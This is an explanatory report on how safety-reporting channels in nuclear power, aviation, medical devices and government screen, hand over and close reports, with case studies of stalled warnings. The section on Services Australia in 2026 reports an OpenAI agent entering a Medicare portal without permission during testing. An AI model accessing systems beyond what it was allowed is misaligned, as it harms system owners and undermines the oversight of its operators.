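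Entergy's plants also had to report their own events to the rest of the industry. In 2005 a coordinator drafted an account with the department concerned, two managers reviewed it, and the plant's general manager or a designee approved it. INPO's guideline was to notify the industry within 50 days of an event, and a plant could post a preliminary account earlier. By 2011 a plant that had completed a root cause investigation needed the general manager's approval to withhold the lessons from the industry. Under a similar rule, a senior person at United would have had to approve the airline's 1974 decision to warn only its own crews.

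### The NRC's screening

The plant with the clogged intake also reports to the NRC, where the report goes to the Operating Experience Clearinghouse, a team with members from several offices. The team also collects inspection findings, INPO documents, defect reports, foreign reports and concerns from NRC staff. The NRC's *NRR Reactor Operating Experience Program* (2019), an office instruction better known as LIC-401, sets a target of screening and distributing more than 90% of items within 10 days and all of them within 30.

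The team sorts items into two levels. Level 1 items appear neither important to safety nor relevant to other plants, and the team emails summaries of them to specialists who may be interested. Level 2 items may be important or affect other plants, so they need further evaluation. If the team lacks the information to decide, it puts the item in Level 1, marks it "continue to follow" and screens it again later, for example when the plant finishes its root cause analysis. This handles a report whose cause isn't yet known better than Entergy's 2005 code did.

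The team considers numerical criteria as well as judgement. One is whether the event created at least a one-in-a-million chance of damage to the reactor core. When the event is a period with safety equipment out of service, analysts calculate how much the absence added to the risk:

added probability = (core damage rate with the equipment out − normal rate) × time out of service

For example, a hypothetical plant has a normal rate of 20 in a million per year, which rises by 120 to 140 in a million when one pump is out of service. If the pump is out for four days, the added probability is 120 × 4/365, or about 1.3 in a million, which meets the criterion for Level 2. If it is out for only two days, the added probability is about 0.7 in a million, which is too low to meet the criterion.

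A calculation like this includes only failures that someone thought to model, so the NRC also lists 16 qualitative grounds for Level 2. They include an unexpected response by the plant, operator actions that substantially affect safety, a possible new kind of failure, a pattern of similar events and a suspected counterfeit part. An event in another industry, such as aviation, can qualify if the nuclear industry might learn from it. Any issue can also qualify if a subject matter expert from the responsible branch asks for a Level 2 screening. If team members disagree, the leader polls them.

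The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) similarly advises organisations, in its nuclear safety guide SSG-50, to select events for analysis by their importance to safety, while also looking for adverse trends among the minor ones. The NRC's programme likewise does not try to resolve minor issues individually, but its analysts may study them together.

Under the NRC's instruction, a Level 2 item usually goes to an issue manager, who evaluates it with help from technical staff and sends a closure memo to the branch chief. A recommendation to do nothing must include a reason. The chief then decides what to adopt, consulting other managers "when necessary", and so can close an issue alone. The NRC reissued the instruction in 2019, but staff later told auditors that nobody had used the process since 2018.

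The NRC instruction *Procedures for Handling Deficiency Reports* (2025) covers defects in safety equipment. A coordinator gives each report a unique number, tracks it in a database and contacts the plant or supplier if the extent of the problem is unclear. The Clearinghouse screens the report and records who is responsible for passing the information on. The NRC defines no formal performance measures for this process and judges whether it works through inspections, public feedback and internal coordination.

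### Pilots' reports

Routing is simpler at ASRS because it does not have to decide whether an event applies to its own site. According to NASA's programme briefing, at least two analysts read each date-stamped report within three working days, though NASA has also given the limit as five days. The analysts categorise the report and decide whether it needs full analysis.

ASRS analysts can issue an alert bulletin for a more serious hazard and a "For Your Information" notice for a lesser one. ASRS records a basic category for every report it receives, but only some get a full analysis.

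For those that do, an analyst codes details such as the type of aircraft, the phase of flight and the apparent causes, and may telephone the reporter. Staff then remove identifying details, check the coding and add the record to a public database. Because the record no longer names the reporter, researchers who later have questions about it usually can't get them answered.

Airlines handle many pilots' reports through Aviation Safety Action Programs, which are voluntary agreements between an airline, the FAA and usually a union. Suppose a captain descends 400 feet below her assigned altitude because she entered the wrong figure in the autopilot, and she reports it to her airline. The airline's programme manager logs the report and puts it on the agenda of an event review committee, which has one member each from the airline's management, the union and the FAA.

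The members first decide whether to accept the report into the programme. They exclude reports involving apparent crimes, drug or alcohol abuse, intentional falsification or intentional disregard for safety. If they accept the report, they discuss what happened, whether the captain needs training and whether the airline should change its procedures.

Under FAA advisory circular 120-66B, the committee decides by consensus, meaning that every member finds the decision acceptable, even if some would have preferred another. If the members cannot agree on a case involving an apparent violation or a pilot's qualifications, the FAA member decides, so the union and the airline cannot stop the regulator from acting.

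The committee has more power to act than ASRS. Its members know the airline, can question people and can send a recommendation directly to the department that would carry it out. The programme manager follows up each recommendation and reports progress at later meetings, and should record the reason if the airline rejects one. But the committee is less independent than ASRS, and a captain has to trust a process that includes her employer and her regulator. The committee also sees only one airline's events, though airlines can reduce this problem by forwarding their reports to ASRS.

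### Reports about patients

If an infusion pump gives a patient ten times the intended dose and the patient needs emergency treatment, a hospital in the United States reports the serious injury to the pump's manufacturer. The manufacturer investigates and normally reports to the FDA, then sends a supplementary report if it learns more.

A company need not report an event, however, if it has information from which a qualified person would reasonably conclude that the device was not to blame. The FDA's Part 803 lists physicians, nurses, risk managers and biomedical engineers as examples of people qualified to make this medical judgement. The company must keep the information that the person used. A crucial screening decision, possibly the only one a clinician makes about the event, can therefore take place inside the company that sold the pump. An inspector can examine the file later, but only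 if she knows to look for it.

The FDA receives more than two million device reports a year and has to choose which ones its clinicians and engineers study closely. Deaths and unusual injuries are obvious priorities, but Part 803 does not guarantee that an FDA clinician will read each report, even in these categories. For many types of device, the FDA also lets manufacturers combine similar malfunctions in a quarterly summary, so one entry may cover many events. A reviewer who wants details of a single event then has to ask the manufacturer.

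In England, a nurse would record the same overdose in her hospital's incident software, which sends a copy to the national system, Learn from Patient Safety Events. The hospital's safety staff handle the local response. Clinicians at NHS England mainly read individual reports of events recorded as causing death or severe harm, and search the rest for problems. If they find a hazard that could affect other hospitals, they can issue a national alert with required actions and a deadline. Hospitals must then record when they have completed the actions.

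Sorting by harm makes sense when clinicians can read only a small fraction of the reports, but it works badly for near misses. If a nurse notices a tenfold dose before she starts the pump, she records no harm. The same pump fault may kill the next patient, but her report is much less likely to reach a national clinician than if the patient had been harmed. Nuclear screeners avoid some of this problem by asking what an event could have led to. A health service could do the same by adding a question about the worst plausible outcome, although reporters would answer it inconsistently and clinicians would have more to read.

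### The diesel generator groups

A report can pass screening and still fail to reach a specialist. This happened in the NRC's programme, according to *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Use of Operating Experience* (2025). The NRC's Office of the Inspector General (OIG), which is independent of the agency's managers, carried out the audit.

The audit covered emergency diesel generators. A reactor needs electricity for cooling even after it shuts down, and the diesels must supply it if the plant loses outside power. American nuclear plants have 234 of them. The NRC has two technical review groups for diesels, one for electrical problems and one for mechanical ones. Their members are specialists who have other jobs but are also supposed to look through the reports for patterns that the Clearinghouse might miss.

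The auditors worked from April 2024 to April 2025. They compared the NRC's practice with its own instructions and with federal standards for internal control, and interviewed headquarters staff and inspectors from all four NRC regions. They also analysed 94 inspection findings about diesels from March 2019 to May 2024, all in the lowest significance category, and found no continuous upward trend.

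They concluded that, overall, the NRC used operating experience effectively when it inspected diesels, but they found problems with its review groups. Of the 14 members listed on the NRC's internal website, nine did not know that they belonged to a group, one had left the agency in 2022, and another had not worked in the listed office for about eight years and had never evaluated a diesel report. Only three knew that they were members. One of them had just joined, another received reports by email without instructions for using them, and the third could not recall any current guidance.

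The branch that ran the programme was supposed to notify new members by email. When the auditors asked for these emails, it could produce only three that had gone to the diesel groups. A manager explained that a new employee had been unfamiliar with the task and had not written to everyone.

NRC OIG also found that, although the branch sent reports to the groups through a database, the groups had no formal way to return their evaluations. Each group was supposed to submit an annual report, but the auditors could not find any. One member had evaluated an issue with the branch's staff through meetings and emails, but then had nowhere on the website to record the result.

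Staff disagreed about who should write the guidance for each group. People in the branch said the group's leader should, while the manager of one group member said the branch should, because it owned the process. LIC-401 describes the groups' three-phase process in only three sentences, too few to resolve the disagreement, and some members had never heard of the document. Staff had written 11 informal instruction sheets to fill its other gaps, but not everyone used them. The NRC had formally evaluated the programme every two years from 2006 to 2012, then stopped for lack of resources.

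Nobody noticed for years because a broken handover looks much like a working one. The branch may hear nothing from a review group that examines 50 reports and finds nothing worrying, just as it hears nothing from a group whose members don't know it exists. If a reply had been required, even one line saying that two named people had read the reports and found no pattern, the lack of one would have exposed the problem in the first year.

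The audit does not show that the failure made any plant less safe. The auditors identified no diesel problem that the NRC had missed, and inspectors were getting information by other routes. The auditors looked at only 14 people in two groups, and the NRC's groups on other subjects may have worked better. But the steady number of minor findings is only mildly reassuring, because specialists are there to notice a new kind of failure while it is still rare, and one or two such cases would hardly change the total.

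### The agency's reply

The NRC did not dispute the findings. On 2 October, King (2025), the agency's acting executive director for operations, set out planned actions in *Staff Response to the Office of the Inspector General's Audit*. In an enclosure, *Staff Response to Recommendations from OIG-25-A-10*, the NRC accepted all seven recommendations. It promised procedures for the review groups, accurate membership lists, a central place for evaluations, better training and periodic assessments of the programme, with target dates of January 2026 for some actions and June 2026 for others.

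At least two recommendations were still open after the NRC's next update. The inspector general's follow-up page, NRC OIG's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Use of Operating Experience*, records that on 7 July 2026 the NRC reported new membership lists, said it had contacted the members and asked to close the membership recommendation. The auditors refused because they had seen the new lists but no evidence that the diesel specialists had heard about their membership, and because the new page for evaluations contained no diesel analysis. The training recommendation also stayed open, and the NRC moved its target for completing the work to December 2026.

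The auditors were right to refuse and to ask for proof that the members had been told they were on the list. The people on the original list had not known they were on it, and a corrected list could have the same fault.

Reorganisations can break these connections again. Valve Magazine (2026) reported in February that the NRC aimed to have a new structure in place by the end of September, so some of the team and branch names used here may already have changed. The NRC had also been waiting for decisions about the reorganisation before deciding whether to update LIC-401 or move its contents elsewhere. Anyone who reorganises a reporting channel should send a test report along each route afterwards and check that a named person answers.

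### Comparing handovers and closure

The table compares what happens after intake. "Closure" here means the point at which somebody stops work on a report.

| Channel | First screening | Handover | Who closes it | How the organisation tracks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entergy, ordinary review | Coordinators, then a panel of managers | Assigned review with a due date | Operating experience manager or designee | Database and due dates |
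| Entergy, INPO Level 1 report | Same coordinators and managers | Condition report with a named sponsor | Senior managers approve the response | Dated actions, then a check of whether they worked |
| NRC Level 2 item, as written in LIC-401 | Clearinghouse | Issue manager | Branch chief | Closure memo with reasons |
| NRC diesel groups, as audited | Clearinghouse | Database referral or email | Nobody clearly responsible | No formal return of evaluations |
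| ASRS | At least two analysts | Alert to whoever can fix the hazard | ASRS closes its record; the recipient decides on a fix | Voluntary responses to alerts |
| Airline event review committee | Programme manager and committee | Recommendation to the pilot or an airline department | Committee | Progress reports at later meetings |
| FDA device report | Manufacturer, then FDA staff | Request for information or regulatory action | Manufacturer for its investigation; FDA for any action of its own | Event file and supplementary reports |
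| NHS patient safety event | Hospital; national clinicians for the worst harm | National alert if other hospitals are at risk | Hospital | Hospital records that it has completed the alert's actions |

The stronger handovers give a named person a task and a date. Entergy's coordinators assign a review, and late reviews appear on a manager's list. The NRC's diesel groups mostly received information, with no task that anyone could mark as overdue. There may be good reasons to circulate reports for information, but doing so shouldn't count as an evaluation.

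Closing a report also means different things in different systems. ASRS can finish with a report while the hazard remains. An Entergy evaluator can close a review because he believes the existing barriers are good enough. In the sea grass case, he might have closed the review on day 80 after finding a sound procedure for reducing power, which would have been too early if half the operators had never practised it. Entergy's later check of whether the actions had worked could catch such a mistake, but the company required that check for Level 1 reports, not for ordinary reviews. A channel with limited staff could do something similar with little work by reopening a small random sample of closed reports each year and asking the people at the site what had changed.

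## Failures when one person or one inbox holds the channel

The failure in the NRC's diesel groups did no known harm, but other organisations have been less lucky. In the four cases below, a warning reached an organisation that could have acted on it, then stopped or slowed at one person or one inbox. These cases show how channels fail, but not how often, because inquiries into reporting channels mostly follow disasters and scandals.

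### Babcock & Wilcox, 1977–79

On 24 September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio nuclear plant with a reactor built by Babcock & Wilcox (B&W). Water escaped and the pressure in the reactor fell. Steam forming elsewhere in the system pushed water up into the pressuriser, a tank whose water level operators used to judge how full the system was. When the level rose, the operators thought they had plenty of water and cut back the emergency pumps that were replacing what had escaped. The reactor was at only 9% power and they closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes, so nothing serious happened. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, chaired by John Kemeny, later found that the operators had improperly interfered with the pumps.

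Joseph Kelly, a B&W engineer, studied the event and in November 1977 proposed sending customers guidance on when to leave the pumps running. James Walters, in customer service, replied that the operators had responded correctly given their training. His defence was fair, but it should have worried B&W because operators at other plants had learned the same thing.

Bert Dunn, who managed B&W's analysis of emergency cooling, tried again on 9 February 1978. He wrote to Jim Taylor, the manager of licensing, and recommended that operators stop the high-pressure pumps only if the low-pressure pumps had, for ten minutes, steadily delivered more water than the high-pressure ones could, or if the pressure had recovered and the water leaving the reactor was no hotter than normal. Dunn warned that an event like the one at Davis-Besse could well have uncovered the reactor core if it had happened at full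 power. He called it "a very serious matter" and sent copies to ten other people.

The customer service department would have had to pass this advice to the plants, and its staff had a technical objection. D. F. Hallman, a manager there, feared that leaving the pumps on might fill the pressuriser and force water through the relief valves, which could cause damage. On 3 August 1978 he asked Bruce Karrasch, the manager of plant integration, to settle the question. He pointed out that his department had not told the plants to change anything, although Dunn's memos suggested the existing policy could uncover the core. Karrasch had also been on Dunn's copy list in February. Almost eight months after Hallman wrote, he had no written answer and B&W had sent its customers no new instructions.

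On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, another plant with a B&W reactor. When the pressuriser level rose, the operators cut back the emergency cooling pumps, and about half the core melted. The Commission concluded that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had kept the emergency cooling on. The reactor never ran again, and the cleanup cost about $1 billion.

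Better instructions might not have prevented the accident, because operators had learned over years of training to fear an overfull pressuriser, and one letter from the manufacturer might not have changed that. Still, B&W neither sent the letter nor retrained operators in the more than 13 months between Dunn's memo and the accident.

The warning also failed to reach the plants by other routes. In January 1978 an NRC official pointed out that operators might make this mistake. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned power company, analysed the same problem, and his work reached both B&W and the NRC. The NRC did not warn the plants. The Commission therefore blamed both B&W and the NRC for disregarding earlier warnings, so it is hard to treat Karrasch's silence as the sole cause.

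After the accident, the NRC investigated whether B&W had broken Part 21, the defect-reporting rule. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Babcock & Wilcox NPGD/Possible Violation of 10 CFR Part 21* covers an inquiry that ran from 25 October to 26 November 1979. The NRC was also slow to answer one of its own commissioners. In July 1979, John Ahearne asked four questions about newspaper reports that B&W had had information that other plants needed. Denton (1980) answered the last of them six months later, in *B&W Analyses of the September 24, 1977 Accident at Davis-Besse*.

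### The FDA and Abbott's infant formula, 2021–22

In February 2021 the US Department of Labor received a whistleblower's complaint about Abbott's infant formula factory in Sturgis, Michigan. Three days later it forwarded the complaint to an FDA email address for such complaints. *The FDA lost a whistleblower complaint about unsanitary conditions* (Shastri, 2024) reports that one of several employees who managed the inbox archived the email by mistake. The FDA found the complaint in June 2022, after a reporter asked for it.

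The FDA took more than 15 months to address the complaint and had not properly assigned responsibility for handling whistleblowers' reports, according to *The Food and Drug Administration's Inspection and Recall Process Should Be Improved* (2024), an audit by the Office of Inspector General at the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department. Agri-Pulse's *FDA agrees it needs to improve infant formula response* reports that nobody was permanently in charge of the inbox at the time. The FDA's national consumer complaint coordinator would have been the natural person to run it, but that post was vacant from January 2020 to July 2021, according to *FDA's Failures in the Infant Formula Debacle Cry Out for Reform*, an opinion piece from the American Council on Science and Health.

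A second whistleblower complaint arrived in October 2021, addressed to several senior FDA officials. This one reached people in the agency, but senior leaders did not learn of it for nearly four months. The American Council on Science and Health blames problems in the FDA's mailroom and the lack of a procedure for passing serious complaints upward. The auditors confirmed that the FDA's escalation procedures were inadequate and found that it had set no time limit for starting urgent inspections. The factory inspection began 102 days after the complaint arrived, apparently before senior leaders had learned of the complaint.

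The inspection began on 31 January 2022. On 17 February the FDA warned the public not to use certain formula from the factory, and Abbott stopped production and recalled some of its products. Abbott had about 40% of the US market, and the factory made about 40% of Abbott's US supply, so it supplied roughly a sixth of the national total. The shutdown contributed to a national shortage.

The harm caused by the delays is harder to determine. The FDA received reports of four babies who fell ill with *Cronobacter*, a dangerous bacterium, after drinking formula from the factory, and two of them died. It could not confirm that the formula was responsible, because it either had no bacteria from the babies to test or found no genetic match with those in the factory. Reading the February email promptly might not have prevented the shortage, since an earlier inspection might also have shut the factory.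 But FDA inspectors visited the factory in September 2021, seven months after the Labor Department forwarded the first complaint. The agency normally follows up complaints at the next scheduled inspection, so the inspectors missed an obvious chance to check the whistleblower's claims.

The FDA accepted all nine of the auditors' recommendations. By October 2026 the HHS Office of Inspector General had closed eight, including one to train other staff to do the coordinator's job and watch the inbox. It closed that one in April 2025, more than four years after the email went astray. The one still open concerns the FDA's power to order a recall of infant formula.

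### The US road safety regulator and General Motors

The Office of Defects Investigation at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, collects drivers' complaints and decides whether a possible defect needs investigation. For years it failed to recognise a fault in General Motors (GM) cars whose ignition switches could slip out of the "run" position, shutting down the engine and disabling the airbags. Scovel (2015), the Transportation Department's inspector general, reported that GM had recalled 8.7 million vehicles in the United States since February 2014 because of the fault, which had been linked to more than 110 deaths and 220 injuries.

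The auditors found that NHTSA received about 330 complaints a day. One employee went through more than 78,000 in a year, spending seconds on each while also doing other work, according to The Truth About Cars' *NHTSA Failed Consumers Over Automotive Safety* (2015). Even if he had spent eight hours a day only on complaints, he would have had less than a minute and a half for each. In *Statement on DOT Inspector General Report* (2015), Clarence Ditlow said that just one person did the first screening of all complaints, and compared it to sorting the mail. Ditlow ran the Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group that had long criticised NHTSA, but his description fits the auditors' numbers.

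Staff set aside about 90% of complaints at this first stage. A regulator may have good reason to do so, since many drivers complain about defects that endanger nobody, and the several news reports that describe NHTSA as "ignoring" these complaints overstate what happened. But a person who has only seconds for each complaint cannot reliably tell which ones matter. Automotive Fleet's *Audit report critical of fed safety investigations* quotes the auditors' finding that the screening was not thorough. Screeners were also supposed to search for similar complaints in their own subject area, but half of them told the auditors they did not do this consistently. One said he used his "gut feeling" to judge what the office was interested in, according to the Center for Auto Safety's extracts from the audit.

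The first screener's workload only partly explains why NHTSA missed the GM defect. Information about the defect also got past intake to staff who had more time to assess it, and they misjudged it. Drivers had complained about airbags in certain GM models as early as 2003, and in November 2007 the office considered a formal investigation but declined to open one. It had also overlooked a state trooper's report, supplied by GM, which suggested that a faulty switch might have stopped the airbags from working in a fatal crash.

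The agency then made one official responsible for watching the issue. When that official left in 2008, the agency did not replace them, and the issue went unaddressed for another six years, according to Consumerist's *Another Report Finds NHTSA Failed To Hold Automakers Responsible For Defects* (2015). The original decision might have done much less damage if somebody had reviewed it again in 2009 with another year of crash reports.

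If NHTSA had opened an investigation in 2007 that led to a recall by, say, 2009, dangerous cars would have come off the road about five years sooner. NHTSA's mistakes did not cause all 110 deaths, however. GM had known about trouble with the switch for years without recalling any cars, and many of the deaths happened before the regulator could reasonably have ordered a recall.

Scovel's office made 17 recommendations, including quality checks on complaint screening. NHTSA's administrator, Mark Rosekind, told the Senate that the agency would complete all of them by June 2016, according to Vehicle Service Pros' *NHTSA under fire for its recall management processes*. The Transportation Department also announced that three outside experts would advise on the changes. These were plans, and an auditor would have to check a sample of recent complaints to know whether the screening had improved.

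### Services Australia, 2026

In June 2026, an AI agent from OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, entered a Medicare statistics portal without permission while researching medical spending in an internal test. An AI agent is a program that can carry out a task over many steps without a person directing each one. The portal belongs to Services Australia, the agency that runs payments for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance.

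The most detailed account is Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament on 23 November. Three entries in the table below come from other reports. HotNews.ro's *Ironia OpenAI* dates the meeting to 1 September. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) gives the date when Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details. Both rely on the Guardian's reporting. The entry for the public announcement comes from the Associated Press' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*. Times are Australian Eastern Standard Time.

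| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5am | The agent enters the portal. It is still 18 June in the United States, and the government later uses that date. |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident after reviewing earlier test and training runs. |
| 1 September | Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, meets Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, and does not mention it. |
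| 10 September, 2.42am | OpenAI emails an inbox that Services Australia keeps for cybersecurity tips from the public. |
| 11 September, 2.12pm | Staff find the email in a daily sweep and start triage. |
| 14 September | Staff begin checking whether the reported weakness is real. The agency's security chief alerts other technology executives. |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the weakness. Services Australia tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity agency. |
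| About 19 September | The news has reached the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the national AI Safety Institute, nine days after the email. |
| 22 September | Services Australia contacts OpenAI for details for the first time, and the company gives officials a technical briefing. |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the incident. |

The inbox caused only a small part of the delay, though it attracted most of the ridicule. OpenAI sent its email 84 days after the incident, by the American date. For about the first 55 days it apparently had not noticed what its agent had done, and for the other 29 it knew but did not tell the agency. The email then went unread for about 36 hours, the only delay that a team watching the inbox day and night would have prevented.

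OpenAI attributed the delay between discovery and notice to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. It could have sent a short notice first and the explanation later, as nuclear plants do, although companies need time to find out what happened and a false alarm would have wasted officials' time. TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government* reports that OpenAI later accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

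OpenAI also chose a poor channel for its report. Services Australia published the email address for reports of security weaknesses, so the company had some reason to use it. But Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that Katy Gallagher, the responsible minister, admitted that the inbox was prone to hoaxes and that the agency could manage it better. OpenAI's email described a "security vulnerability" in the agency's system, which a hurried reader could have taken for a tip about a possible problem. A telephone call would have made clear that an agent had already entered the system.

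Services Australia was also slow to act after it found the email. Staff read it on a Friday afternoon but didn't begin to validate it until Monday. The agency had a Cyber Security Operations Centre that worked around the clock, but the released documents first mention its analysts on Monday night. The email offered a briefing and supporting evidence, but the agency took 11 days after reading it to ask for details. Gallagher said the government was not confident that it knew what the agent had been doing until that briefing. Staff could have phoned OpenAI that Friday afternoon and learned much of this before the weekend.

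The government said that nobody's personal information had been accessed, and in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* Marles called the impact relatively minor. Services Australia closed the portal and moved its data to a safer system. But the weakness stayed open for a month after OpenAI had recorded it, because the people who could close it did not know about it. If the portal had held patients' records, the delay could have caused serious harm.

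### Six failures and their signs

The six failures below often overlap, and an auditor can look for each of them before anything goes badly wrong.

| Failure | Where it happened | Sign for an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Absence: the holder leaves or is away, and nobody takes over | NHTSA's official in 2008; the FDA coordinator's vacant post | Open reports still assigned to someone who has left; no entries in the log during holidays |
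| Overload: too many reports for the time available | NHTSA's first screener | Working hours divided by the number of reports leave only seconds for each |
| Misjudgement: the reviewer understands too little or draws the wrong conclusion | Walters's reply at B&W; NHTSA's decision in 2007 | Rejections without reasons; a fresh reader who disagrees with many of them |
| Conflict of interest: the person or company deciding would pay for taking the report seriously | B&W reviewing its own guidance; OpenAI deciding when to disclose | Embarrassing or expensive reports take longer or get milder labels than others |
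| Unclear ownership: several people could act and none has to | Dunn's memo; the FDA's inbox | Recipients give different answers when the auditor asks who must act |
| Silent loss: the report disappears and no one notices | The FDA's archived email | The sender's list includes reports that are missing from the receiver's |

Absence is the easiest failure to check for. An auditor can pick ten reports from the list of open ones and telephone the people named beside them. The NRC's inspector general found the diesel groups' outdated membership lists in much the same way.

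Comparing the number of reports with the time available to review them can reveal overload, often before anybody has made a serious mistake. Overload tends to cause misjudgement because a hurried reviewer drops the slower parts of the job first. A driver's complaint about an airbag that failed to open may look like an isolated failure until somebody searches for others about the same model, and NHTSA's first screener had no time to search.

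Misjudgement is harder to identify because a reasonable decision can look foolish after an accident. Hallman's worry about overfilling the pressuriser was a real engineering question, and Dunn's advice needed an answer to it. An auditor should therefore give a sample of rejected reports to a qualified reader who does not know the outcomes, and should also check the reasons on file. In 2013, for example, NHTSA declined to investigate 32 of 56 proposals concerning light vehicles. That proportion alone does not show whether its staff chose well, but an auditor can learn a good deal from the reasons they recorded at the time.

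There's no proof that self-interest decided either of the cases listed under conflict of interest. Karrasch may have been busy, and OpenAI may have spent a month checking. But a reactor manufacturer that tells its customers to change their emergency procedures is admitting that its earlier advice was dangerous, and a company whose agent has broken into a government computer can expect bad publicity. Without having to establish anyone's motives, an auditor can compare how long the organisation took over reports that were awkward for it with how long it took over the rest. Labels are also worth checking. According to The Truth About Cars, NHTSA staff told the auditors that manufacturers used other terms for what most people would call a fire.

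Sending a report to many people can look thorough even when it is unclear who should act on it. Dunn's memo had 11 recipients, including people from several departments, and he might reasonably have felt that he had told everyone who mattered. A good test is to ask each recipient separately what they are supposed to do with the report. If most say they received it for information, nobody is responsible for acting on it.

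Silent loss is the most dangerous of the six for an auditor who works only from the receiver's records, because the lost reports are not in them. The FDA's log could not have shown that a complaint was missing if nobody had entered it, but the Labor Department knew what it had forwarded. If the two agencies had compared lists monthly, they would probably have found the missing email within weeks. Where senders keep no list, as is usual with the public, the auditor can send a few test reports and check whether they arrive.

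Reports can also disappear after someone has logged them. The DOT Office of Inspector General told the Senate in testimony that NHTSA's main database had not tracked what happened to consumers' complaints. Without a record of the outcome, an auditor could not tell whether an engineer had considered and rejected a complaint or had never opened it. By the time of the testimony, NHTSA had acted on the recommendations about this.

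### The case for a single owner

Even after cases like these, there is a strong argument for putting one person in charge of a channel. When several people can deal with a report, each may assume that another has done so, and if nobody has, none of them is clearly at fault. A single owner cannot assume this. She knows which reports are open, remembers that two earlier ones concerned the same pump, and can decide without calling a meeting. People who send reports know whom to call, and her manager knows whom to ask when a report goes missing.

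The FDA's lost email is the best evidence for this view. Several people looked after the inbox, but it was nobody's job to account for every message. Adding two more people to the rota might have made things worse, whereas a single permanent coordinator would have had a reason to keep a log and to ask the Labor Department whether anything was missing.

But the FDA did have a post for such a person, and it stood empty for about 18 months. At NHTSA, one official had the clear task of watching the GM problem, and the task ended when the official left. Naming an owner creates accountability only while somebody holds the job, so a channel that depends on its owner needs a way to keep working when that person leaves.

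The B&W case gives the argument mixed support. For most of 1978 nobody clearly had the job of deciding what to tell the plants. Kelly had written to customer service and Dunn to the licensing manager, and customer service later passed the question to plant integration. A manager responsible for warning customers about hazards could have brought Dunn and Hallman together in February and settled their disagreement, or at least told the plants that the question was open. From August, however, the question had an owner, because Hallman had put it to Karrasch by name, and it still went unanswered. By then B&W needed a deadline and somebody above Karrasch who would notice when he missed it.

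NHTSA's first screener is the clearest evidence against leaving the whole job to one person. Everyone knew who did the first screening, so unclear ownership could not be blamed when it went badly. Holding him accountable for every complaint would have been unfair and useless, because no one can read 330 complaints a day carefully. A single owner needs enough staff to do the work and the authority to say when there are too few.

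Services Australia's cybersecurity team clearly owned the inbox and followed its routine of checking it daily, so it found the email at the next check. The larger delays came before and after that. The government seems to have had nobody who was required to telephone the sender and tell the rest of the government the same day. At OpenAI, a single person responsible for notifying outsiders might have written to Australia in August, but that person might also have been the one who decided to wait. A single owner would then have changed nothing without a fixed deadline or an independent colleague who could overrule them.

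The cases therefore support having one owner who is responsible for all reports, but not making that owner the only person who can read, judge or close them. Someone else must be able to open the inbox when the owner is away. Reports the owner rejects should have a route to another reader, and reports about the owner's own work should go to someone else from the start. The number of extra people needed depends on the volume of reports and the harm a missed one could cause.

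Adding people can bring back the FDA's problem, in which everybody had access but nobody was responsible, if they all share one vague duty to monitor the channel. The risk is much smaller if each person has a separate task that leaves a record. For example, the owner logs every report and makes sure it gets a decision, while a colleague compares her log with the senders' lists once a month and signs the result. Each can then see if the other stops.

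The owner also needs a superior who regularly checks what is still open. The HHS Office of Inspector General recommended that the FDA's senior leaders receive periodic reports, perhaps monthly, on unresolved whistleblower complaints, and the FDA had arranged this by January 2025. Such a list, sorted by age, takes a few minutes to read. At B&W in the autumn of 1978, it would have included Hallman's question about the pumps every month, with Karrasch's name beside it.

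## How many reviewers a channel needs: second readings, deputies and software

To decide how many reviewers to ask for, the owner of a channel can start with reading time, which is the number of reports multiplied by the minutes each one takes. The channel also needs people to catch the first reader's mistakes and to cover for her when she is away. In a small channel, those needs can matter more than reading time.

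### Reading time

A reviewer who works seven hours a day, 220 days a year, has 1,540 hours a year for reports, or about 128 a month, before subtracting time for meetings and training.

ASRS receives far more reports than most channels. It received 106,087 in 2023, or 408 per working day, according to NASA's briefing. For its 2025 filing, NASA assumed up to 126,000 a year, or 10,500 a month. In April 2026, NASA said it usually received more than 10,000 a month, although the figure for February was lower.

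None of these three documents gives the number of analysts, and the last published count is from around 2011. InvestigateWest, a news outlet, reported then that about 10 part-time experts read every report within three days but fully processed only 20% of them. Full processing meant contacting the reporter, writing a summary and adding the report to the public database. Linda Connell, who then directed ASRS, said its funding had been flat since 1997.

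The staff has probably grown since then. According to NASA's briefing, the analysts have more than 600 years of aviation expertise between them. If they average 25 to 30 years each, there are about 20 to 24 analysts. This is only a rough guess, because Hooey (2021), in *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, gave 10 years as the minimum for each analyst, and there could be as many as 60 if most are near that minimum.

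The share of reports that get full processing seems to have fallen. *Project AVIAN-S*, a paper on software for analysing safety reports, puts the number of public ASRS records of events in 2019 at 6,428. That is about 6% of the 107,879 reports ASRS received that year. The true share is higher because ASRS merges reports of the same event. If each record combined two reports on average, it would be 12%.

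The table shows why ASRS can't fully analyse every report. It assumes 10,500 reports a month, two five-minute screenings per report and two hours per full analysis.

| Share fully analysed | Screening hours a month | Analysis hours a month | Full-time analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 1,750 | 1,260 | About 23 |
| 20% | 1,750 | 4,200 | About 46 |
| 100% | 1,750 | 21,000 | About 177 |

The five minutes and the two hours are guesses, but they roughly fit the budget. NASA expects to pay its contractor about $22.50 per report for labour. The first row of the table implies about 17 minutes of work per report, which would cost that much if an analyst's hour cost about $80.

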